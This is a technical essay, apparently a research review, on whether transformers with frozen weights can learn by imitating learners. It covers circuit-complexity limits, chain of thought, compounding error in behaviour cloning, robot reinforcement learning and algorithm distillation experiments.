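The second layer in the example needs the errors 1.5 and 3, which don't exist until the first layer has finished. A thousand more examples would lengthen the sums and, with noisy data, improve the estimate, but two layers would still take only two gradient steps. Each layer of a transformer processes all positions in parallel and can use only what the layers below it have computed. The Breakout copy would have to imitate millions of gradient steps, but one commenter on Byrnes's essay concluded that a transformer with *D* layers can take at most on the order of *D* steps in a forward pass, however long its context.

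*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a related limit by comparing transformers with circuits made of simple gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the context length. This condition is mild, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20 and real models use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than anyone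 could use in practice.

Most complexity theorists believe that many step-by-step problems lie outside TC⁰. One is tracking a finite-state machine as it reads symbols and moves among a fixed set of states, much like keeping track of five cups while somebody shuffles them. If the theorists are right, no choice of weights lets a fixed-depth transformer do this exactly for inputs of every length. They have not proved this, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that TC⁰ might still turn out to contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Even if the theorists are right, a transformer could succeed on inputs up to some length, which could be long enough for practical purposes.

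This theorem does not by itself establish the commenter's claim, because the commenter counts the steps in a process, while TC⁰ concerns its result, and even a long process may have a result that takes only a few steps to compute. For example, averaging a million numbers one at a time takes a million steps, but a single attention layer can average them all at once. In the regression example, a learning rate of 0.4 would have given the right answer in one step. The multi-layer networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained also outperformed plain gradient descent with the same number of steps, because they had learned to transform the inputs between steps to speed up convergence.

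Even when a problem needs more depth, it may not need much. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer can follow any finite-state machine if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the context length. The usual way to save depth is to combine the effects of neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on, so that a million steps take about 20 rounds. Gradient steps on a linear model can be combined in this way. There is no known way to do the same for a deep network, because the effect of each step depends in a complicated way on the weights that the earlier steps produced. This is a good reason to think, though not a proof, that no forward pass can reproduce millions of Q-learning updates.

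### What writing out the steps adds

These limits apply to a single forward pass. A model that writes text runs a new pass for every token, and each token carries some of the last layer's output back to the first layer. If a model with *D* layers writes *T* tokens, the longest chain of computation has about *T* × *D* layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much a transformer gains from writing tokens before answering depends on how many it writes. For an input of *n* tokens, writing about log *n* tokens helps little, if at all. With about *n* tokens, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of *n*, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Feng and colleagues had earlier found a problem in modular arithmetic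 that transformers can solve with a chain of thought and probably can't solve without one. Li and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that a transformer that writes only a logarithmic number of tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size.

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The tape itself isn't stored, so to read the current symbol, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote then. The original construction relies on an idealised form of attention, but a 2026 theorem in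 Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey shows that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write.

Gradient descent benefits in the same way. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step if it must answer immediately, but can carry out many steps if it writes out intermediate results. In the example above, it could write 1.5, read it back and then write 2.25. Chen and colleagues' theorem about simulating gradient descent is a far more general version of this result.

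A learner with a million weights has to write down a million numbers after every update. At one token per number, a single update would fill a million-token context window. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is likely to be intractable in practice. Their theorem and that of Chen and colleagues guarantee only that suitable weights exist. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the link between such theorems and the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

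### Can notes take the place of updated weights?

The activations a transformer stores as it reads are the keys and values from each layer. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that, for the next token, adding to this store isn't much different in principle from changing the weights. With linear attention, the two are equivalent. In the regression example, the stored keys and values act on the new input exactly as the matrix Δ*W* would.

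Byrnes replied that information never travels from later layers back to earlier ones. If a model computes something at layer 60 while reading page 10, then on page 500 it can use the result only from layer 61 upwards. Suppose a new subject has an idea C that builds on B, which builds on A, and none of the three is in the model's weights. On every pass the model has to work up from A before it can use C, and it may run out of layers. Byrnes doesn't think notes help, because they are just more tokens, like extra pages in the textbook. A human student's brain has changed by the time she rereads her notes, whereas the model's weights have not, and it has to understand the notes from scratch within each pass.

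The commenter answered that a written token does carry a result from the last layer back to the first. A model that has grasped B could write an explanation suited to its own early layers, perhaps an analogy with something it has already learned. The activations stored at the end of that explanation would hold the idea in a form that later passes could use quickly. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write such explanations, and to try another when one fails. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this. Byrnes predicted that no text could teach a subject like linear algebra in one pass to a model that had never encountered it.

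Another participant pointed out that each token passes on little information. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. Longer notes carry more, but only what the model can put into words.

Byrnes describes the mechanism correctly, but his conclusion needs a further premise. In the Turing machine construction, each pass also processes the notes from scratch with only a few layers. The computation can still continue indefinitely, because each pass only has to find the right entry and take one small step. Processing the notes from scratch therefore prevents the network from learning a new subject only if understanding that subject requires a step that is too deep for one pass and can't be split into smaller ones. Byrnes believes something like this, but no theorem supports or refutes it.

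Merrill and Sabharwal built a fixed transformer that correctly runs any TC⁰ circuit described in its context. A network with frozen weights can therefore follow a new procedure from a text description, as long as the procedure is shallow. But somebody has to supply that description. A model learning on its own would have to invent the procedure, write it down in a usable form and then build on it. The theorems show that activations and notes can replace weight updates if the network starts with the right weights. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such weights and whether the notes would be short enough to be practical.

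### Learning algorithms that imitation provably passes on

For some simple learners, theory covers the training as well. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, consider a transformer that trains on recordings of a teacher. In each recording, the teacher spends *T* rounds learning to do well in a different random environment, and the transformer learns to predict its next action from everything that has happened so far. This is behaviour cloning, with the whole history as the situation. The transformer's weights then stay fixed, and it faces a new environment by itself. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the difference between the student's and the teacher's expected total reward is at most

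$$c\,T^2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *n* is the number of recordings and *c* is a constant. 𝒩 measures how many noticeably different behaviours transformers of the chosen size can produce, and ε measures how far the best of them falls short of the teacher.

This formula reflects Byrnes's point about the closest match, since more recordings can make the part with *n* as small as one likes but do not change ε. Lin and colleagues then show that ε can be tiny for several well-known learning algorithms by constructing a transformer that imitates each one.

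One of them is LinUCB, which chooses repeatedly among options whose average reward is a linear function of their known features. It estimates that function by regression, adds a bonus to options whose estimates are uncertain, and picks the option with the highest total. A transformer can imitate it with a number of layers that grows roughly as the square root of *T*, because each layer performs one step of an accelerated form of gradient descent. UCB-VI learns to act in a world with a limited number of states, over episodes of *H* steps. A transformer can imitate it with 2*H* + 8 layers however many episodes the agent plays, although the layers have to get wider. The number of layers doesn't have to grow with experience because UCB-VI essentially learns a table of counts and averages, which attention can total in parallel.

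The teacher doesn't have to be a learner. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer to predict the best action in each environment, given a history of play that may be poor. The transformer can't tell for certain which environment it is in. If the history implies a 70% probability that the left-hand lever is best, the transformer minimizes its loss by choosing left with probability 0.7. This rule is a well-known learning algorithm called Thompson sampling, and its choices become less random as evidence builds up. Lee and colleagues prove that such a transformer can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its training data. However, training it requires knowing the best action in every training environment.

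Lin and colleagues' guarantee rests on the strong assumptions that training finds the best-fitting weights and that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training ones. In early experiments, their students did poorly when the rewards shifted or when a run lasted longer than the recordings. For LinUCB, the number of recordings needed to keep the guaranteed gap per round constant grows roughly as *T* to the power 5.5, where *T* is the length of a run, so runs ten times as long would need some 300,000 times as many recordings. Far fewer may be enough in practice. A small eight-layer transformer came close to LinUCB after training on 100,000 runs of 200 rounds.

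These results refute the general claim that imitation can't pass on a learning process to a network with frozen weights, but they don't cover the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind. The students fill in a table or a short list of numbers whose meaning the designers chose in advance, and they never have to form a new concept. The environment also stays the same throughout a run, whereas a system that kept learning for years would constantly face changes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys what happens when the environment changes and old experience in the context may mislead the model. It lists a theory of limited, outdated or conflicting context among the open problems.

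### Recurrent models with a very large state

Byrnes concedes that a recurrent network with a large enough state could use that state in place of another learner's changing weights. Over a history of *T* tokens, the network updates its state *T* times in sequence, without having to put its intermediate conclusions into words. The TC⁰ limit no longer applies, because the number of sequential updates grows with the length of the input. One commenter proposed getting a similar effect with a smaller change, by letting a transformer's first layer receive its last layer's activations from the previous token.

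Such a model would be slow to train. Transformers owe much of their success to processing a whole text in parallel, and Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits. A recurrent network would therefore gain little from an update that can be computed for all positions at once. If the updates had to run in sequence and each took a thousandth of a second, one history of ten million moves would take nearly three hours, and training would have to go through a great many histories. More hardware would let several histories run at the same time, but it wouldn't shorten any of them. The extra depth also wouldn't answer Byrnes's other objection, that training would never find the learning rule.

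## Theory and experiments on situations the demonstrator never showed

A system that kept learning for months would constantly reach situations that nobody had demonstrated. Imitators can run into this problem within a single short task. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a study of a robot arm practising with little human help, describes a simple case. The arm had learned to put down a cube from recordings that all began in the same home pose. On its own, it succeeded the first time, but in a practice loop, where each attempt began wherever the last one had ended, it failed five times out of five.

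Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it encounters in use. An imitator's own errors can also cause this shift. Suppose a network that copies a human driver steers slightly too far to the left. It now sees the road from an angle that the driver's recordings don't contain, so it steers less accurately and drifts further.

### How a small error rate grows over a long task

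Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert visits, the copy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps. For simplicity, assume the expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

1. Until their first disagreement, the copy is exactly where the expert would be. The chance that it disagrees at some point is therefore at most the sum of the error rates at all the steps, which is *T*ε.
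2. After that, the copy may be somewhere the expert never went, and its error rate no longer tells us anything. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most *T*.

Multiplying the two gives the bound, where *J* is the expected total cost:

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 per step, the copy has at most a 10% chance of leaving the expert's path during a 100-step task. If it leaves, it can make at most 100 extra mistakes, so the bound on the expected number is 10. For a 1,000-step task the bound is 1,000, so the copy could get every step wrong.

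Some problems come fairly close to this worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. A slip makes the later items wrong until a second slip cancels it. With the same error rate and sequence length, their formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong items, compared with 0.1 if a slip affected only one item.

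### Asking the expert about the copy's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Train a copy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the training data.
4. Retrain the copy on all the data so far, and return to step 2.

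This is still imitation, because the copy trains only on the expert's answers, but the expert now shows it how to get back on course.

To get the new bound, let ε be the copy's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now compare two runs. In one, the copy acts for the first *t* steps and the expert finishes the task. In the other, the expert takes over one step earlier. The runs differ only in who acts at step *t*, so their expected costs differ by at most *u* times the chance of a disagreement there. Adding up these differences over all *T* steps leads from a run by the expert alone to a run by the copy alone:

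$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

If a wrong action leads to only one mistake, *u* is 1 and the bound is 0.1 mistakes, compared with 10 for the earlier bound. If it leads to five mistakes before the expert recovers, the bound is 0.5. But if even the expert can't recover, for example because the car has gone over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears.

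The comparison between 10 and 0.1 is a little unfair because it uses the same ε for errors on the expert's path and errors in the situations the copy reaches by itself. A copy that errs once in a thousand steps on the expert's path may err more often in those situations, which are more varied. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*. Still, DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

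### When plain copying is enough

The *T*² bound gave behaviour cloning a bad name for long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that this was partly undeserved. The older argument estimates the chance of leaving the expert's path by multiplying an error rate per step by *T*, whereas they bound that chance directly. Suppose the copy minimises the usual log loss on *n* complete demonstrations by an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation. Suppose also that the copy chooses among |Π| possible policies and that one of them matches the expert exactly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward it loses compared with the expert is at most

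$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *R* is the largest total reward that a run can earn. The length of the task matters only through *R*, as long as |Π| doesn't grow with it, which is a reasonable assumption if the network uses the same weights at every step. If each step can earn up to 1, *R* equals *T* and the loss grows linearly. Suppose the guarantee limits the chance of straying to 10% in a 100-step task. It gives the same 10% for the same number of 1,000-step demonstrations, so the bound rises from 10 to 100 and not to 1,000.

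Under these conditions, no method can do better on every problem, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does. Querying the expert still helps on particular problems, such as one Foster and colleagues construct in which the expert's first move is very hard to copy but the consequences of getting it wrong are easy to correct.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between copy and expert did not grow significantly with the length of the task. It did grow when the task was to close a string of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings need a more complex expert. In all these tests, the expert was a neural network and the copy had the same architecture, so the copy could in principle match the expert exactly.

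That assurance doesn't extend to language models that imitate people. Writers don't always continue a text in the same way, and with an unpredictable expert the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as *T*², whether or not the learner can ask the expert questions. It is also unknown whether a transformer can match a human writer exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* proves that when no exact match exists, any next-token training objective can do worse than the best available copy by a factor that grows in proportion to the sequence's length. If Byrnes is right, his frozen copy of the deep Q-network would be an extreme case.

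### Movements that can never be copied exactly

A system trained to copy an expert can choose exactly the same chess move or token, but a robot's motors take continuous values, so its copied movements will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grew by 10% per step would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

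This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push dies away by itself. The proof uses two machines that respond differently to the same commands. Each has an expert whose steering suits that machine but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which machine the copy is driving. Sending no commands would be safe on both machines but would imitate the experts badly. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the demonstrations well will therefore destabilise one of the two. In simulations of such a system, random commands or none at all worked better than any of the learned policies.

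Two common robotics techniques are exceptions to the theorem: committing to a sequence of actions in advance, and using a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. Behaviour cloning can also succeed if the demonstrations cover enough of the space around the expert's usual path. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponentially growing error in the worst case.

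When there are only a few demonstrations, making them more varied doesn't always help. In *Practice Is Not Free*, a robot arm trained on 43 demonstrations within a small taped area succeeded there in 10 out of 10 trials. An earlier version, trained on 51 demonstrations spread over a wider area, succeeded in 8 out of 20. The narrowly trained version would presumably have been less useful outside the taped area.

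### Language models that read their own mistakes

Text is made of discrete tokens, so the exponential result doesn't apply to it. But a language model reads back everything it has written, including its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of this with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model gets a dictionary that maps common words to integers from −99 to 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

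If a model got each step right with a fixed probability *p* and never corrected itself, the number of steps it could complete without error half the time would be

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If accuracy stays constant, a model that is 99% accurate at each step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9% accuracy it has the same chance of completing 693. The real models did much worse than their first answers would suggest. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in the main test, was almost perfect on the first turn, yet within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, whereas people usually get better at a task with practice.

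The growing length of the conversation could have explained the decline alone. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were right, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this further drop self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct answers, but they still made more mistakes when the history contained errors.

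A likely explanation is that these models learned to continue a text in the most probable way. If so, their problem differs from the robot arm's. None of the arm's recordings began in the wrong pose, but language models are trained on plenty of text that contains mistakes. Someone who has got the last ten sums wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, and a faithful imitator should predict that, so better imitation would not necessarily help.

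Reasoning training did help. Qwen3 models trained with RL to think before answering were as accurate on turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. RL may have taught them to produce the correct answer rather than the most likely continuation. But the software also removes their earlier reasoning from the context, and they didn't refer back to their previous answers, so they may have been starting afresh on each turn. There is some evidence for both explanations. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors, while deleting their earlier turns reduced it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that RL taught the models to recover from mistakes rather than ignore them.

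Agents that carry out long tasks sometimes have to deal with their earlier mistakes, because a bad edit to a file is still there on the next turn. Studies from 2026 suggest that they recover mainly when they get outside feedback about what went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that coding agents often fail to notice their mistakes but recover anyway, because running their code gives them detailed feedback. Agents that operate a computer through its screen notice their errors but don't get such feedback and remain stuck. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually got past explicit error messages, sometimes by trial and error. They were much worse at remembering details from the instructions when there was no error message to prompt them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that models can't reliably correct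 their own reasoning without an outside check, and sometimes make it worse.

Even outside feedback can make a model's next attempt worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a tool call right after being shown that it failed, and cites earlier work in which retries went wrong more often when the failed attempt was still in the context. Deleting the attempt keeps the model from copying it from the context, but also removes the information about what went wrong.

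Agents also show signs of learning within a task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had recovered from one error and then made another. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. When the type was the same, the second recovery usually took no longer than the first. This could be a narrow kind of in-context learning, but some types of error may just be easier to fix, which would produce much the same pattern.

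### What robots gain from their own attempts

Robot experiments allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can train one robot on human data alone and let another also learn from its own attempts. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, using a system called HIL-SERL. For most tasks, an operator first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over briefly when it goes wrong. The reward comes from an image classifier that judges whether the robot has completed the task. Training the classifier typically takes about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which an operator can collect in five minutes.

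The competing robots learned by imitation, in most cases with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the human decides when to step in. They had the same number of practice episodes and about as many corrections. For Jenga and object flipping, where corrections are impractical, they learned from a larger set of plain demonstrations.

| Task | RL practice (hours) | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
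|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a USB cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |

Across all the tasks, the average success rate was 49.7% for imitation and 100% for HIL-SERL. The HIL-SERL robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for the robots trained by imitation. More demonstrations did not improve imitation at pan flipping, where its success rate was 47% with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200. But RL needed human data too, and it never succeeded on the three tasks where Luo and colleagues tried it without demonstrations or corrections.

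HG-DAgger's poor results are surprising given the linear bound. Its success rate fluctuated during training, and its need for corrections didn't steadily fall. The theory assumes an expert who gives good answers in every situation, but a real operator takes over halfway through a movement and isn't perfectly consistent. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint in *π*0.6*, where they found corrections useful for fixing large mistakes but not for subtler things such as speed.

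A method called RECAP applies a similar idea to a large robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. The company points out that simply training the robot to copy its past attempts would teach it to repeat its mistakes. So people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action counts as good if it improves the predicted outcome by more than a set threshold. The robot model is then trained to imitate all the recorded actions, each labeled good or bad. In use, it always receives the "good" label, so the reward, which comes from the success and failure marks, determines which actions it imitates.

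RECAP more than doubled the number of successful espressos and folded items of mixed laundry per hour, and roughly halved the failures, compared with a version that had only human demonstrations for the task. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Two rounds of 300 attempts each, without corrections, raised output by 50% for T-shirts and shorts. Each round of box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

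Newer studies mostly point the same way:

- *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pooled the attempts of up to 96 robots that had already learned from demonstrations and HG-DAgger. They trained on their own successful actions, with extra practice on those that resembled the moments before a failure. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.
- *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a rise from 43.4% to 75.1% over four tasks on a real robot, after RL with feedback from a learned model of the world.
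- *Z-1* (2026) went from 67.4% to 80.6% on 24 simulated kitchen tasks.
- Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, got by with a few hours or even minutes of practice on precise movements, because RL only had to train a small network that refines a large model's actions.

*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), on a robot that moves chess pieces, is an exception. In simulation, a model trained on 1,000 demonstrations succeeded 29.9% of the time. Adding 1,000 of its own attempts with variants of RECAP gave between 29.8% and 31.4%, and copying the successful attempts gave 32.9%. With 1,000 test trials per model, differences this small could be chance. But in a longer training run, using ten times as many demonstrations raised the success rate from 31.7% to 60.2%. So a robot's own experience isn't necessarily more useful than an expert's, and a robot that fails most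 of the time may have little good behaviour to learn from.

### Who knows the right answer?

DAgger's guarantee is relative to the expert, so it does not ensure that the copy will do better than the expert. DAgger also needs an expert who knows what to do in every situation the copy reaches. A driver can reasonably be expected to know how to correct an imitator that has drifted to the left. But if a copy of a scientist reached a problem that no scientist had solved, nobody could supply the label.

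A reward removes part of this limit. The HIL-SERL robots became faster and more reliable than robots trained only to copy their teachers, without being shown every movement that made the difference. But someone still had to define success. A person can easily see whether a memory card is in its slot, even if they couldn't reliably put it there themselves. In a new field of science, much of the work is finding out which questions and concepts are worth pursuing, and there may be no quick test for that.

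A system can handle some new situations without an expert or a reward. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general robot model that can operate unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and that got a new type of robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot. Physical Intelligence attributes this to recombining skills from different tasks. Byrnes explains language models' programming ability in much the same way, and he would not count it as open-ended learning.

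The robots' improvement also took place outside the deployed model. In RECAP, a training program changes the weights after each batch of attempts, and people label the results and reset the scene. Each round starts again from the original pretrained model, because Amin and colleagues found that this helped to prevent drift. Only the data therefore accumulates from one round to the next. The robot acts with fixed weights between rounds, and these experiments do not test whether it could keep improving if the retraining stopped.

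## Experiments that train a model to imitate a learner

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer on recordings of other systems learning by trial and error. Its developers then freeze its weights and give it a new task, on which it can improve only by using what is in its context window. In one experiment, the recordings came from a deep Q-network, so that experiment resembles Byrnes's thought experiment on a small scale.

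### How algorithm distillation works

1. Researchers choose a family of tasks, such as finding a hidden goal in a room, where each task puts the goal somewhere else. They train a separate RL agent (the teacher) on each of many tasks until it plays optimally.
2. They save each agent's history from its first clumsy attempts onwards, including what it observed, what it did and what reward it got.
3. A transformer (the student) trains on stretches of these histories that cover several episodes, an episode being one attempt at the task. It learns to predict the teacher's next action.
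4. The researchers freeze the student's weights and start it on a new task with an empty context window. Its own observations, actions and rewards fill the window, and the oldest ones drop out once the window is full.

As with Lin and colleagues' student models, the training loss is the behaviour cloning loss with the history added to the situation. The stretches of history have to span several episodes because a teacher hardly changes within one episode but improves over several. To predict the teacher's next action accurately, the student has to predict what a slightly better player than the one in the window would do. If it makes the same kind of prediction from a record of its own play, it should improve, and then improve again from the record of that better play.

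Laskin and colleagues tried this on several families of tasks. In Dark Room, the student moves around a grid of 81 squares. It can tell which square it is on, but it can't see the goal and gets a reward only for standing on it. Each episode starts in the middle of the grid and lasts 20 steps. In Dark Key-to-Door, the student must find a hidden key and then a hidden door, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. Watermaze is a three-dimensional pool with a hidden platform, and the student sees the pool only as small colour images. In the bandit task, the student gets 100 pulls on a row of ten slot machines.

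The grid teachers supplied 2,000 histories and the Watermaze teachers 4,000. For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained an identical student on recordings of experts who had finished learning. They also trained a network called RL² directly with reinforcement learning for a billion steps, as a rough upper limit on performance.

The student improved during use in every family of tasks, while the model trained on experts mostly failed to. The student matched RL² on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it on Watermaze. In Key-to-Door, it was trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks and reached near-optimal play on mostly unseen ones. On the slot machines, the odd-numbered machines paid best 95% of the time during training, and the even-numbered ones paid best 95% of the time in the test. The student still did nearly as well as its teacher's algorithm, but RL² and the model trained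 on experts did not.

Improvement began to appear with a window of about one episode, but near-optimal learning required two to four episodes. In another test, Laskin and colleagues filled the window with mediocre play from a teacher's history. The student trained on experts stayed at roughly that level, while the one trained on histories kept improving until it was close to optimal.

They also found that the student needed less experience than its teacher, mostly because of how they prepared the histories. The grid teachers ran 100 copies at once and pooled what they learned, so each copy's history contained a hundredth of the experience but showed the improvement from all of it. For a teacher that ran only one copy, they kept only every tenth episode, which made the teacher appear to learn ten times as fast. A perfect imitator of either kind of history would therefore need less experience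 than the teacher. The teacher's final score was still slightly higher than the student's.

### Learning the answer or learning how to learn

Byrnes hesitates to take these results at face value and links to an earlier critique, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*. According to the critique, the Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, so a student could do well by wandering until it finds a reward and from then on walking straight back to that square. It would need no general method for planning or for weighing exploration against reward.

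Counting the possibilities supports this. Identifying one square out of 81 takes log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3 bits of information, and locating both a key and a door takes 12.7. A student has to find out only that much about a new task, because it can learn the rest in training, including how to move and that the goal stays in place. By contrast, the deep Q-network in Byrnes's thought experiment has to find values for all its weights.

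The same rule would explain why the student trained on experts failed. Its recordings contained only successes, so it had no examples of what to do when the reward doesn't come.

Byrnes thinks the whole line of research blurs a distinction between "learning object-level things from the teacher" and "learning how to learn from the teacher", and he finds only the second exciting. The walk-back rule falls somewhere between the two. It is a very modest learning process, because a student that follows it does better with experience on a goal it has never seen, without any change to its weights, but has nothing left to learn once it has found the goal.

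The short window limits learning too. A window of four Key-to-Door episodes covers 200 steps, while the test ran for 1,000 episodes, or 50,000 steps. Whatever the student still knows at the end therefore has to be visible in the last 0.4% of its experience. That is enough when one good episode reveals the whole answer. In a large environment where chance plays a part, the evidence would drop out of the window before the student had collected enough of it.

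According to the critique, there would also be strong evidence of a general learning algorithm if a student trained only on Dark Room learned, during use, a task that involved fetching keys and opening boxes. The student that mastered Key-to-Door doesn't provide this evidence, because it had trained on that task.

### Ending the histories early

Byrnes's own test keeps the student in the environment it was trained on but leaves the teacher's best play out of the training data. Suppose a teacher eventually scores 100 at some game. The researchers delete everything that happened after it first reached 40, train a student on what remains and let the student play for a long time. If the student has learned only the teacher's strategies, its score should level off at around 40. If it has learned how the teacher improves, it should continue to 50 and 60, as the teacher did, using strategies that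 don't appear in the training data.

Laskin and colleagues' experiments couldn't have produced such a result. They trained their teachers to optimal play, which left no room above them.

The deep Q-network made a random move about one time in ten, even late in training. A copy that always makes the most probable move leaves out the random moves, so it might score 45 from its first episode without having learned anything. To show learning, the copy's score would have to keep rising with experience, rather than merely exceed the teacher's.

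Dark Room would be a poor environment for this experiment because a half-trained teacher sometimes finds the goal by chance, and a student that knew the walk-back rule would soon outperform it. The task needs a long series of improvements in which later strategies depend on earlier ones, which is why the chess version of Byrnes's argument covers improvement from Elo 2500 to 3500.

### Students that meet an unfamiliar robot

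A commenter on Byrnes's essay thought that *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) already contained a counterexample. The teacher was PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, learning to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers thinned out the teacher's histories by keeping play only at intervals of a set number of updates, which they call the gap. With a gap of 8, the student sees some play from before the first update, then some from after the eighth, then some from after the sixteenth.

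The commenter pointed to a graph in which the student's score climbs steeply over about 30 episodes while another line stays flat. The commenter took the flat line to be the PPO teacher, so the student seemed to have scored far higher than its teacher. Byrnes replied that nobody can learn to improve by imitating a teacher that isn't improving. He guessed that the training data ran well beyond the episodes on the graph and included much better play. The commenter agreed that a gap of 8 requires a teacher that ran eight times as long, and conceded, "You're right, I misread the graph." *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, labels the flat line in its version of the graph as a random policy, which would mean that the graph doesn't show the teacher's score.

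In the thesis, a larger gap also made the student learn faster during use. At the largest possible gap, where the student trained to predict the finished teacher's actions from the start, a student with only one task learned the optimal policy. This bears on Byrnes's distinction, because faster improvement can mean that the student learned more of the solution during training.

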